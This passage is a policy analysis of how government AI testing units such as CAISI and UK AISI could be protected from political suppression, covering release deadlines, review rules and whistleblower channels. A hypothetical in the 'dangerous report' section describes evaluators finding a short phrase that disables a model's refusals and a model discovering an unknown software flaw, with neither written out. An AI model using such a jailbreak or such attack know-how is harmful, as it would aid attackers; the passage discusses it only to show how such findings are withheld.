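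OMB works for the President, so the directives are partly a promise by the White House to restrain itself. A law that Trump signed in January 2019 gave them firmer legal support. In October 2024 OMB used that law to issue a regulation, *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units*, which requires departments to leave the content and timing of statistical releases to 16 recognised statistical bodies. The directives and the regulation were in force when Trump dismissed McEntarfer in August 2025. OMB can revise them without Congress, although changing the regulation would normally require public notice and comment. Anyone copying them should therefore check the current text.

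NIST is not one of the 16 bodies, so CAISI has none of this protection.

### Early access and public rebukes in the UK

The Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 lets British ministers set the rules for their own early access to official statistics. A 2008 order generally lets them and selected officials see statistics up to 24 hours before release, and departments publish the job titles of those who do. Statisticians objected for years that a day was long enough for ministers to prepare a flattering account. In July 2017 the Office for National Statistics stopped giving ministers early access to its own figures, though other departments could continue to do so.

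The UK also has a regulator that responds when politicians misuse a figure. The Office for Statistics Regulation, part of the UK Statistics Authority, can write to a minister and publish the letter. In September 2017 the authority's chair, David Norgrove, told Boris Johnson, then Foreign Secretary, that his claim about recovering £350 million a week after Brexit was "a clear misuse of official statistics". Norgrove couldn't fine Johnson or make him withdraw the claim, and Johnson stood by it. But the statisticians who produced the underlying figures didn't have to contradict a senior minister themselves.

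AI evaluators have nobody independent to correct ministers who misstate their findings. If a minister said that UK AISI had found a model safe when it had found the opposite, the institute's own staff would have to correct their boss in public or leave the error uncorrected. The institute's reports aren't official statistics, but bodies outside the official system can adopt the statistics code voluntarily, and UK AISI could do so without a new law.

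### Where a company or minister can stop an AI evaluation

A jobs report uses data from thousands of employers, none of which can stop the report, but an AI evaluation often depends on a single company that controls access to the model and may dislike the result. The table shows who can stop an evaluation at each stage.

| Stage | CAISI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access agreement | Company can decline | Company can decline | Company risks a fine if it refuses |
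| Testing | Commerce or the White House can change priorities | Ministers can change priorities | The Commission's leaders can change priorities |
| Company review | Company can claim trade secrets or withhold its next model | Same as CAISI | Company can claim confidentiality and contest the findings |
| Security review | Officials with classification powers can withhold details or the whole report | Ministers can withhold it on security advice | The Commission must protect security-sensitive information |
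| Decision to publish | Commerce or the White House can refuse | Ministers can refuse | The Commission can refuse |

The large developers' lawyers may have limited what CAISI can publish through the access agreements, before anyone ran a test. US law lets an agency keep results from a cooperative research agreement confidential for up to five years, and NIST's list of the centre's releases mentions an agreement of this kind with OpenMined, a non-profit. CAISI's agreements with the large developers may contain similar terms, but they aren't public, and Commerce removed even its description of three of them in May.

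Anyone can download and test models with openly released weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). CAISI therefore doesn't need permission to test models from a Chinese developer that publishes its weights, and doesn't risk losing future access by criticising that developer.

During testing, a superior can stop an evaluation by moving staff or computing time elsewhere, and may have a good reason to do so. It helps if different staff maintain good relations with a company and score its model. NIST describes a Partnerships team at CAISI that manages agreements with leading developers, separate from the Frontier Assessment team. This separation is useful only if the Partnerships team can't edit the scores or the text of the findings.

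Companies have fair reasons to read a draft. They can point out that the testers misconfigured the model, identify a trade secret, or fix a weakness before criminals learn about it. But they can also keep asking for meetings to delay publication until after the launch.

Security officials can also block a report by classifying it, either for a real security reason or as a pretext. Obama's 2009 executive order forbids officials to classify information to hide an error or prevent embarrassment. But the official who applies that rule to a report usually works for the administration that the report would embarrass.

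The EU AI Office must consult a board of member states before it evaluates a model. Despite its legal powers, its findings may be the hardest for outsiders to see, because an evaluation can become evidence in a case against the company. The AI Act also has strict confidentiality rules and no general duty to publish evaluations.

### The halt to CAISI's publications

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave several departments 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government systems, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model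 for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order says it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing.

The order doesn't mention CAISI or tell anyone to stop publishing. It gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through the director of NIST. Agencies are to share the classified assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order doesn't mention sharing them with the public. The process covers hacking, so the order gives no obvious reason to withhold a finding about a subject such as biological weapons.

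The instruction to stop publishing is known only from press reports. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's story, names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of those officials. CAISI was expected to continue testing models and sharing its results inside government. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the President's AI agenda.

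Hsiao (2026) gave much the same account a day later in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, but took it from another outlet, so it isn't separate confirmation. No written version of the reported instruction is public, and its exact scope isn't known.

The reported reason was concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. There is a sensible argument for caution, since a hostile government can use a published score to identify the model most worth stealing, and developers can use a detailed method to train a model to pass the test. Working closely with the NSA may also make it harder for CAISI's staff to separate what they can publish from what they can't.

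But these are reasons to remove details or withhold particular reports, not to stop publishing altogether. Companies already publish many test results for their own models, and UK AISI continued to publish, including its September evaluation of GPT-6 Astra. NIST still describes CAISI as leading "unclassified evaluations" of national security risks. If the NSA runs the classified tests, the case for letting somebody else publish the unclassified results is stronger.

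Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, made a similar case on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser. Budd (2026) relied on the Journal's story and didn't claim to have seen the instruction. He supported the order's security aims and praised the NSA's expertise. But he argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's work on the Chinese developer DeepSeek helped businesses avoid unsafe models. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

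Budd also wrote that the order lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with researchers. A more natural reading of the text is that the director decides which models are covered and the agencies decide together on sharing.

### What CAISI has published since

CAISI soon published again, releasing its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). Six days later, CAISI and its British counterpart released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that CAISI published its findings on Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, on 17 September. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and cited the assessment alongside their own evidence of the model's weak safeguards.

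NIST's list includes guidance on handling incidents during AI training and the draft on measuring uplift, so the Associated Press story that ABC News carried in November was too broad in saying that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". But every assessment of a particular model on the list since June is of a Chinese model.

The halt may never have covered Chinese models, or officials may have granted exceptions. It is also unclear how much the public lost, because the identifiable model assessments on the list from CAISI's first year under that name also seem to be of Chinese models. The clearest example of a report on an American model is a joint pre-release test with the British from before 2025, when CAISI was still the AI Safety Institute. The halt may mostly have prevented reports on American models, which CAISI had not yet begun to publish regularly.

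The assessments of Chinese models include American models for comparison. The GLM-5.2 summary names OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, both several months old by then. In the Kimi K3 assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) report that the "most cyber-capable U.S. models", which they don't name, completed an average of 28.5 steps of a 32-step simulated attack, against 17 for Kimi K3. Readers therefore learn much more about the Chinese models than about the more capable American ones.

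In August, five Democratic senators sent the administration more questions in a letter mainly about the sudden export controls on Anthropic's models in June (U.S. Senate, 2026). They asked what standards the administration would use to restrict a model, what CAISI's role would be, whether outside experts could take part in the classified tests, and how a company could challenge the results.

In a letter dated 13 August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to justify the reported block on assessments (Khanna, 2026). Khanna also complained that the centre no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, though it was supposed to publish such evaluations "as appropriate" under Trump's AI Action Plan. The published summaries of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are consistent with the complaint,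 since they cover capabilities and safeguards but not censorship. Khanna asked for a reply by 1 September, and none is public.

The White House said it had finished its voluntary testing framework on 1 August, but didn't publish the rules. On 1 September Protect Democracy, a group that often challenges the administration in court, sued four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act to get them. The group also wanted the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the framework, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Its *Complaint* (2026) asked the court to speed up the disclosure. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

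If the pause was only meant to last while the administration carried out the order, much of the reason for it disappeared once the framework was finished. Nobody has publicly said whether the pause is over. No public evidence shows that a particular finding provoked it, so it doesn't look like retaliation against an evaluator. But it shows that a few officials can stop CAISI's reports without giving a public reason.

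### A release rule for AI evaluations

A good release rule would make publication the default, so that an official who wanted to stop a report would have to do so visibly.

The firewall would start with a deadline for releasing findings. Sixty days should be enough, even for a report that needs company and security review, because CAISI released its GLM-5.2 assessment nine days after completing it and the joint Kimi K3 assessment a week after the model came out. The UK government's social researchers already have a comparable norm of publishing within 12 weeks of agreeing a final report.

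The clock for releasing findings has to start at a moment that no superior controls. If it starts when a manager declares the tests complete, the manager can delay release by asking for more tests. Evaluators could instead register each evaluation and its end date before they begin, and have to explain any extension. For released models, the register could be public. The AI Security Institute did something similar informally in July when it announced that it would test Kimi K3 once the weights were out. For unreleased models, an entry with just a number and a date would be enough to tell later if an evaluation had disappeared.

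Company review and security review should run at the same time, for perhaps 15 working days each. The company could propose factual corrections, identify trade secrets and write a reply to be published with the report. This would give it a fair hearing but no veto, because the evaluators would decide which corrections to accept. They would also keep a record of the changes.

Reviewers could remove only four kinds of material: instructions that would materially help someone carry out an attack or build a weapon, details of flaws that nobody has fixed, properly classified information, and genuine trade secrets. "National security" on its own would be too vague a reason, because an official could use it to withhold almost any bad result for an important American company. Reviewers could not remove material because it might cause embarrassment, a fall in a share price or trouble with an ally.

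An official who wanted more time would have to sign a written explanation citing one of those four grounds. The delay would end after 30 days unless the official renewed it with new reasons. In Britain, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee sent Prime Minister Boris Johnson a report on Russian interference in October 2019. He didn't clear it until after the December election, and it came out in July 2020. He had no binding deadline, so critics of the delay couldn't point to a date he had missed.

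The unit would also keep a public record of everything it withheld, giving the date, the ground and the next review date for each item. The same British committee prints asterisks where it has removed secret material, so readers can at least see that something is missing. If CAISI had kept such a record since June, Budd and Khanna wouldn't have needed a newspaper to find out whether it was withholding anything.

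Finally, an outsider with a security clearance would read every withheld report in full and decide whether the stated reason for withholding it was real. The reviewer could be a retired judge with technical advisers, or a scientist with no recent ties to the developers. A department shouldn't be able to choose or dismiss its own reviewer. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund independent evaluators, which might help find suitable reviewers.

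In the US, the outside reviewer probably shouldn't be able to order a release. The President has strong constitutional claims over classified information, and someone who could overrule him might also count as an officer whom he can dismiss. It would be safer for the reviewer to publish an unclassified opinion and send the full version to the intelligence committees in Congress. An unfavourable opinion would embarrass the administration, though it might not get the report published.

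A deadline for publishing findings would bind the White House only if Congress put it into law. The wording matters because, in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court held that courts can compel an agency to act only where the law requires a specific action. Someone with standing could sue to enforce "publish within 60 days" but not "publish as appropriate."

The main drawback is that testers could lose access to models. A company that can decline a test may do so if it knows the result will come out in 60 days, and the company with the most worrying model has the best reason to decline. Using the same terms for every company and publicly recording which ones refused would help a little, but CAISI and UK AISI might still test fewer models. That could do more harm than good if the private tests were getting dangerous flaws fixed. A reasonable compromise would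 guarantee the company time to fix a flaw but not let it keep the result secret forever. The EU AI Office has less need to compromise, since a company there can't refuse without risking a fine.

### Trying the rule on a dangerous report

Suppose CAISI tests an American model shortly before its launch. The model breaks into a simulated company network in seven of ten attempts. The evaluators find a short phrase that switches off the model's refusals, and the model finds a previously unknown flaw in widely used server software. The evaluators' draft report contains the scores, the phrase, the attack code and a description of the flaw.

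The evaluators register the draft and send it to the company and the security reviewers on the same day. The company shows that one of the three failed attempts was due to a broken test machine, and the evaluators correct the count to seven of nine. The company also asks the evaluators to remove the score, saying that customers will misunderstand it. The evaluators refuse but print the company's explanation. The security reviewers remove the phrase, the code and the description of the flaw, which CAISI passes to the people who maintain the software.

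On day 60 the public learns what the model can do, how the evaluators tested it and that its safeguards failed. CAISI states in the public record that it withheld three items and when it will reconsider them. Google's Project Zero, a team of security researchers, offers a useful precedent for the later release. It normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details.

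The Kimi K3 assessment shows that this kind of report is practical. It reports that Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack once in ten attempts, and includes the caveat that the test network had no active defenders. For another test, which used known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, it gives the success rates without any attack code. Companies can learn from the assessment that weakly defended networks are at risk, and it offers criminals very little practical help.

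A biological finding is harder to publish safely. Suppose the evaluators discover that an openly released model correctly explains a step that published papers on making a pathogen leave out. Even naming the step would tell a capable person what to ask the model. Waiting 90 days wouldn't make publication safer, because the company can't recall copies people have already downloaded and, as CAISI pointed out about GLM-5.2, users can get around the safeguards on a model they run themselves.

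The 60-day deadline therefore has to be for deciding whether to publish a finding in full. If CAISI withheld a biological finding because it could help someone build a weapon, it would publish a short notice on day 60 saying so. The notice could leave out the model's name if naming it would prompt people to look for the withheld information. The outsider would check the decision then and again each year, and the health and security agencies would get the full report immediately.

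A dishonest official could try to use the same exception to protect the company in the first example, by claiming that a score of seven out of nine is a hazard. The score contains no instructions, so he would have to argue that it was classified, perhaps because the NSA had used the same test. The outsider could compare the two tests and say publicly that the claim was weak. A President determined to hide the score might still succeed, and might also order CAISI to leave it out of the public record. By then the evaluators, the company and the outsider would all know that he had broken the rule, and the evaluators would need a safe place to report it.

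## Channels for dissent and reporting wrongdoing

An evaluator who learns that an official hid a test result can object inside her agency, report the official for wrongdoing or criticise the decision in public. US law treats these acts very differently. If she argues that the unit chose too easy a test, she is expressing a professional disagreement, and her protection comes mostly from her agency's own policies. If she tells an inspector general that an official hid evidence of a danger to the public, she may qualify as a whistleblower and have a legal claim if her agency punishes her. If she signs an open letter against the government's AI policy while off duty, she has to rely mainly on the First Amendment.

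One dispute can pass through all of these. For example, a disagreement about test design becomes a report of wrongdoing if a staff member discovers that her manager chose the easy test because a company had asked for it.

### Scientific integrity policies and Hurricane Dorian

Most US science agencies have a scientific integrity policy that forbids officials from suppressing or distorting scientists' work. These policies generally let scientists publish and discuss their findings, often after an internal review, and ask for corrections when an official statement misuses those findings. An integrity officer screens complaints and a senior official decides them. The usual penalty is ordinary staff discipline, which is discretionary, and a scientist normally can't go to court to enforce the policy.

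The best-known case comes from NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, which is part of the Commerce Department, as CAISI is. On 1 September 2019 Trump tweeted that Hurricane Dorian would probably hit Alabama and other states. The National Weather Service office in Birmingham, Alabama, answered worried residents with a tweet repeating its forecast that the state was safe. On 6 September NOAA issued an unsigned statement criticising the Birmingham tweet.

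Four people filed complaints, including NOAA's acting chief scientist, Craig McLean. The integrity officer hired an outside body, the National Academy of Public Administration, to investigate. Its panel found that Neil Jacobs, NOAA's acting head, and Julie Roberts, its communications director, had knowingly or at least recklessly violated the policy by failing to consult the Birmingham forecasters and by issuing the statement. The panel cleared NOAA's leaders of a separate charge about instructions on dealing with the media.

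Volz (2020), in *Final Decision on Allegations of Scientific Misconduct*, accepted every finding. He headed NOAA's satellite service, so he was ruling on his own boss. He recorded that Jacobs and Roberts had opposed issuing a statement, twice asked to cut the reference to Birmingham, and felt strong pressure from outside the agency. Jacobs denied any violation. According to CNN (2020), he argued that the panel had never disputed the statement's scientific accuracy and had stretched a policy about scientific activity to cover public relations. Volz answered that the policy covers everything NOAA staff publish as part of its mission, including tweets.

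The remedies were new guidelines, training and better coordination with the Commerce Department. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that McLean regretted that nobody had recommended a punishment for Jacobs. Volz had no power over the Commerce officials who had helped draft the statement, because the policy applied only to NOAA personnel. He recommended that Commerce adopt a policy covering its own leaders. CAISI could have the same problem. If someone in the Secretary's office rewrote a summary and told NIST to publish it, a policy limited to NIST would apply only to the NIST staff who complied.

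Jacobs's career recovered. The Senate confirmed him as head of NOAA in October 2025, although the Union of Concerned Scientists, whose employee had filed one of the complaints, called him unfit to lead the agency. McLean lost the acting chief scientist's post in October 2020, just after he had asked new political appointees to acknowledge the integrity policy. In July 2025 NOAA put Volz on leave, along with a lawyer who had worked on the Dorian case. The agency cited performance issues for the lawyer and an unrelated matter for Volz. The five-year gap weakens the case that this was retaliation, but Jacobs was awaiting confirmation at the time, and a future investigator would certainly notice what had happened to previous ones.

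### The "Gold Standard Science" order

In May 2025 Trump signed *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, an order that changed who handles such complaints. It tells each agency head to put the process under a "senior appointee", meaning a presidential appointee or another political member of the senior executive service. That person can have scientific information corrected and refer staff for discipline. Unless the law requires otherwise, only that appointee may decide alleged violations of the order or of the agency's policies on scientific information.

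AIP reports that the professors David Michaels and Wendy Wagner objected in the journal *Science* to the power the new order gives political appointees. Members of Congress warned in the Office of Representative Tonko's *Letter to President Trump Re Restoring Gold Standard Science* that political staff could investigate scientists, discipline them and "correct" their results. The Dorian case supports the objection. Both people who broke NOAA's policy were political appointees, and under the new order a political appointee chosen by the agency head would have controlled the complaint against the agency head.

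The order tells agencies to allow for dissenting viewpoints and to protect staff from efforts to deter "alternative scientific opinions". It excludes honest error and differences of opinion from its definition of misconduct, and it requires agencies to publish the data and models behind influential findings where security and confidentiality rules allow. The administration's complaint about the old system was reasonable, because career scientists can be too gentle with one another, but an outside panel like NOAA's would address it without making politicians the judges.

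The definition of misconduct covers only fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. It does not cover rewriting a forecast office's message without asking the forecasters, although an agency's own policy may still forbid that. Harvard Law School's *Environmental Justice Tracker* notes that the order returned agencies to the policies in force on 19 January 2021 until they wrote new ones. After a year, *A Not So Happy Anniversary* (Barbati-Dajches, 2026) concluded that the order had weakened protections across the government, though its publisher, the Union of Concerned Scientists, has campaigned against the order.

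The order applies to national security work only as far as the agency head decides. CAISI's evaluations are mostly about national security, so the Commerce Secretary could probably exempt them from the parts of the order that help dissenters, including the duty to publish data.

### How the US nuclear regulator handles disagreement

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has a much more detailed procedure. Its staff can file a "non-concurrence" against a draft. After the agency has adopted a position in a signed document, they can file a differing professional opinion (DPO).

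The directive from NRC (2023) normally requires an employee to discuss the matter informally first. She then fills in a form stating the agency's position, why she disagrees and what could happen if she is right. She also rates the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity, and can list colleagues she would like on the review panel.

A programme manager decides within about 10 business days whether the filing qualifies. The manager may spend another 10 trying to settle it in a meeting between the employee and the official responsible. If that fails, the manager works with the employee and the official who will rule on her filing to set up a panel of NRC experts who had no part in the original decision. The panel reviews the issue and writes a report, and the head of the relevant office or a deputy issues a decision with reasons. The goal is to finish within 135 business days, or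 about six months.

An NRC employee can file a differing professional opinion (DPO) through a manager who keeps her name confidential, but she can't file anonymously. She gets working time to prepare her case, and must carry out the decision she disagrees with while the case is open. If she loses, she can appeal to the agency's most senior staff official, or to the commissioners if her office reports to them. The NRC aims to decide appeals within 77 business days. Contractors can file a DPO but can't appeal. The employee can also ask the agency to consider releasing the file to the public when the case closes.

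Many of these features came from complaints about earlier versions. A review panel recommended adding an appeal, reducing fear of retaliation and linking staff recognition directly to filing a DPO, according to slides from NRC (2002). The 2023 directive also responds to a 2018 internal study of reprisal and its chilling effect.

The procedure can handle a serious safety question, but not always quickly. In November 2008, the head of the NRC's reactor office appointed three experts to examine how the agency was closing a long-running issue, the risk that debris would block a reactor's emergency cooling (Leeds 2008, *Ad Hoc Review Panel*). He was still answering the employee's appeal in July 2009, according to the file list from NRC (2010).

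Staff use these channels sparingly. Charts from the NRC show no more than about 25 non-concurrences in any year from 2007 to 2019, and formal DPOs were rarer. It isn't clear how often filings changed the agency's position. Few filings could mean that informal talks work or that staff are afraid to file, so the number of filings alone is a poor measure of whether the channels work.

Former NRC officials generally value the procedure but want it to be faster. Lutz and Cole (2025), in *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture*, recommend scaling the response to the issue's safety significance and offering more ways to settle early. They work for a group that promotes nuclear power, and most of the participants in their workshop and interviews had been commissioners or managers. People who had filed DPOs might have chosen different priorities.

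### What an AI testing unit would need to copy it

CAISI would first have to record its conclusions in signed and dated documents, even when it can't publish them. An evaluator can't formally disagree with a position that a manager holds privately or shares with the White House only by phone. CAISI should also record which model version the team tested, with what tools and for how long, because honest evaluators are most likely to disagree about those details.

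Six months is also too slow, because a developer may replace a model before an NRC-style panel finishes. If an evaluator believes that poor scaffolding made a model look much worse at hacking than it is, two reviewers could rerun a sample of the tests within 10 working days, before the company releases the model. A slower panel could handle disagreements about general methods, such as how to measure uplift.

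CAISI would find it harder than the NRC does to get independent reviewers, because almost everyone at CAISI who understands a biological test may have worked on it. It could borrow reviewers from the Energy Department's laboratories or from UK AISI, if they had the right clearances and no recent ties to the developer. It would need to arrange this in advance, since a clearance can take months.

An appeal also needs to go to someone who didn't make the original decision. As long as Arvind Raman runs both NIST and CAISI, appealing a decision by CAISI's director to NIST's director would mean asking him to review his own decision. A senior scientist elsewhere in NIST could decide the appeal instead, with a duty to give written reasons and no power over the evaluator's appraisal.

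Finally, if the evaluator loses and still disagrees, CAISI should attach a short dissent to the report. Readers could then judge both arguments, and nobody would have to leak the disagreement. Companies will probably quote every dissent in their own defence, which may worry managers. But companies can already hire experts to criticise a report, and readers gain more from knowing what the testers themselves doubted. A director could set up this procedure without legislation, but could also abolish it.

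### The steps of a US whistleblower claim

The Whistleblower Protection Act, which Congress strengthened in 2012, gives most federal employees a legal claim if their agency retaliates against them for reporting wrongdoing. It covers information that an employee reasonably believes shows a violation of law, gross mismanagement, a gross waste of money, an abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The employee can be wrong about the facts if the belief was reasonable. Disagreement with a lawful policy isn't protected on its own.

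Suppose a CAISI evaluator tells the Commerce Department's inspector general that an official deleted a result after a company complained. The result showed that the company's model could guide an attack on a city's water supply. She has a good chance of proving that her disclosure is protected, because the 2012 law expressly covers censorship of research and technical information where it would cause one of the listed harms. Courts assess a claimed danger by the likelihood, timing and severity of the harm, so a vague warning that AI is becoming dangerous would probably fail.

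Unlike the First Amendment, the act can also protect reports an employee makes as part of her ordinary duties. But a test report describes what a model can do, and it is protected only if its contents amount to one of the kinds of wrongdoing or danger the act lists.

A government AI evaluator can normally disclose unclassified information to anyone, including a journalist, unless a statute specifically forbids it. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an agency's own secrecy regulation wasn't enough to remove whistleblower protection. She should still be very careful with reporters, because releasing a company's trade secrets can be a crime. Reporting to an inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel is much safer.

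Next she must show that the agency took a personnel action against her. Dismissal counts, as do reassignment, a bad appraisal and a significant change in duties, so the act is useful against several of the quieter ways of sidelining staff. She must then prove that her disclosure was a contributing factor, though not necessarily the main one. She can usually do this by showing that the responsible official knew of the disclosure and acted within a year or two.

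The agency then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway, a much heavier burden than in an ordinary dismissal. Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, had told the Washington Post that staff shortages were making parks and roads less safe. She won her job back in the Merit Systems Protection Board's *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2011), even though a court had upheld three of the misconduct charges against her.

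An employee who can appeal her dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board can claim there that it was retaliation for whistleblowing. Most probationary employees, and employees challenging other actions, must start with the Office of Special Counsel (OSC). OSC can investigate, negotiate a remedy, or ask the board to suspend the action for 45 days while it investigates. If OSC closes the case or doesn't agree to act within 120 days, the employee can take the claim to the board herself. Staff in Schedule Policy/Career lose this outside route because the Office of Personnel Management has made their own agencies responsible for enforcing the same prohibitions on retaliation.

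### Success rates and delays

OSC's annual reports from before 2025 show several thousand complaints a year about prohibited personnel practices and a few hundred favourable outcomes, including settlements and informal corrections. A fair guess is that about one complaint in ten succeeds, though one complaint can produce several outcomes and many complaints have no legal basis.

Courts used to be much harsher on whistleblowers. The Senate committee behind the 2012 law counted only three wins for whistleblowers in more than 200 Federal Circuit decisions since 1994. Employers settle many of their weakest cases, so this count understates a good claim's chances, but Congress thought the record bad enough to broaden the law and let whistleblowers appeal to other courts.

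Winning can take years. The Interior Department fired Chambers in 2004, and she returned in 2011. Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to cut security on overnight flights, lost his job in 2006 and got it back in 2015. An AI evaluator who won after that long would return with skills that were badly out of date.

The two agencies that enforce the act have also become less independent. Trump removed the Special Counsel, Hampton Dellinger, in early 2025, while Dellinger was challenging the dismissal of probationary staff. OSC soon dropped those cases. By June 2026 its acting head was Jamieson Greer, also Trump's trade representative. The MSPB had only two members, both Republicans, when it ruled against the immigration judges, according to Bloomberg Government's *Agency Judges' Job Protections Take Hit in Boost for Trump Power*. If either member left, the board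 would again be unable to decide cases.

The claim is still worth having because it puts a heavy burden on the agency and lets the employee demand documents before a hearing, but an evaluator would be unwise to rely on it for her income.

### When the evidence is classified

The June 2026 order gave the NSA a central role in classified AI testing, which makes the choice of channel riskier. An employee who gives classified information to a journalist loses the act's protection and may go to prison. A CAISI evaluator can report such information to OSC or an inspector general, through secure systems and to people with the right clearances.

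The act protects fewer classified disclosures to Congress. It covers them only if the head of an agency outside the intelligence community classified the information and it reveals no intelligence sources or methods. Results classified by the NSA would normally not qualify. The evaluator might therefore be safe telling the Commerce Department's inspector general that someone suppressed a test, but not telling a senator who asked her about it.

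The Whistleblower Protection Act doesn't cover NSA employees. They have separate protections against reprisal, which their own agency and inspectors general enforce, and they can't appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. To reach Congress, an NSA employee can report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency head then has seven days to send the report to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general doesn't forward the report, the employee can contact the committees, but must first tell the agency head and follow instructions on how to do so securely.

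An urgent concern must involve a serious problem in an intelligence activity, and the law excludes differences of opinion about public policy. Suppressing a test of a commercial chatbot might not qualify. In 2019 the acting Director of National Intelligence withheld the complaint that led to Trump's first impeachment, after the Justice Department advised that it wasn't an urgent concern. Congress received it about six weeks after the whistleblower filed it, largely because the inspector general, Michael Atkinson, had told the committees that it existed.

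Congress could fix much of this by stating that hiding or altering a government AI safety test counts as an urgent concern, whoever built the model. It could also let any cleared evaluator take such a case directly to the intelligence committees. The committees can store secret material safely, so the security argument against direct reporting is fairly weak.

### The 2025 dissent letter at the Environmental Protection Agency

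The largest recent test of dissent by US technical staff involved public criticism. On 30 June 2025, about 270 current and former employees of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) signed a "Declaration of Dissent", according to the Office of Senator Van Hollen (2026). They accused the administration of abandoning public health and politicising science. The declaration said they were signing in a personal capacity, although many gave their job titles.

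Justina Fugh, EPA's ethics director, wrote the next day that the signers were "simply exercising their first amendment rights" (Bogardus, 2026, *Zeldin disciplined EPA dissenters after ethics office found no ‘concern’*). On 2 July an agency employment lawyer advised against taking action, but on 3 July EPA put about 140 signers on leave. Lee Zeldin, the head of the agency, said the letter was "riddled with misinformation". Officials also searched the signers' work computers and email accounts.

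The lawyer warned again on 28 August that fired staff could claim illegal retaliation. The next day, EPA dismissed two probationary biologists from its laboratory in Duluth, Minnesota, according to *Former EPA staff sue over First Amendment firings* (Kaeding, 2026). The agency's investigation had found that neither had used work resources to sign, and both had recently received excellent reviews.

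Counts of the punishments differ. The senators said EPA fired 20 people, including seven on probation, and suspended the rest. The largest EPA union said the agency removed nine people for misconduct, dismissed six probationers and issued more than 50 two-week suspensions. The union's count of probationers must be too low, because seven dismissed probationers have sued.

EPA charged tenured staff with "Conduct Unbecoming of a Federal Employee". In one removal notice, EPA (2025) argued that employees must avoid conduct that could harm morale or create disharmony. Government Executive's *EPA workers fired over dissent letter appeal to MSPB* (2025) reports that the agency singled out people in "public-facing" roles for dismissal. The agency has a real interest here, since a member of the public may wonder whether an official who has denounced a policy will apply it fairly. But its case would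 be stronger if it could point to someone who had lost confidence in a signer's work.

Under *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), courts weigh an employee's interest in speaking as a citizen on a public matter against the employer's interest in running an efficient service. The signers appear to have a good case under that test. The ethics finding helps them but doesn't settle the matter. An employment lawyer told Bogardus that staff can comply with ethics rules and still break another agency policy.

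There appears to have been no ruling by early December 2026 on whether the dismissals were lawful. Six tenured employees appealed to the MSPB in December 2025, and their cases were still pending in May 2026. The seven probationers, who had no ordinary appeal, filed suits in mid-2026. Three are suing in Washington and four in Illinois, according to The Daily Signal's *Deep State Strikes, as EPA Employees Who Signed Anti-Trump Letter Sue*. The two Duluth biologists had also complained to the special counsel in December 2025, and that investigation was still open in July 2026.

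The same policy has led to other disputes. In *Betanzo v. EPA* (2026), a dismissed member of the agency's drinking-water advisory council claims that the agency violated the First Amendment and the Whistleblower Protection Act. The whistleblower claim may be harder to win because the act was written for employees and she was an adviser. Democrats in Congress have accused Zeldin of misleading them about the dismissals (Borst, 2026, *Democrats accuse Zeldin of misleading them over fired dissenters*). In September a union sued EPA, alleging that the agency had ended the union's labour contract partly to make it easier to discipline signers (Wagner, 2026, *EPA union sues management over contract termination*).

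Other agencies reacted more mildly to similar letters. PEER's *EPA Alone Pursues Discipline Against Federal Workers Who Signed Dissent Letter* (2026) reports no discipline at NASA or the National Science Foundation. The National Institutes of Health put one signer on paid leave for about six months, and the disaster agency FEMA reinstated more than a dozen after eight months. PEER represents some of the fired EPA staff, but the comparison is useful because the same administration ran all these agencies. The response seems to have depended on who led each agency, so an employee deciding whether to sign can't count on a mild one.

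Signing a public letter would be especially risky for CAISI's evaluators. If several of them called for a halt to training larger models, a developer could cite the letter as evidence of bias whenever the evaluators reported a dangerous result. They have a right to speak as citizens, but they would protect their findings better by leaving out their job titles and not commenting on companies they test.

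### Whistleblowers in Britain and the EU

British whistleblower law covers civil servants, including those at UK AISI, but not employees of the intelligence services. To be protected, an evaluator must reasonably believe that her disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a danger to someone's health or safety, or another wrong listed in the law. The law protects her from her first day on the job and sets no upper limit on compensation for dismissal.

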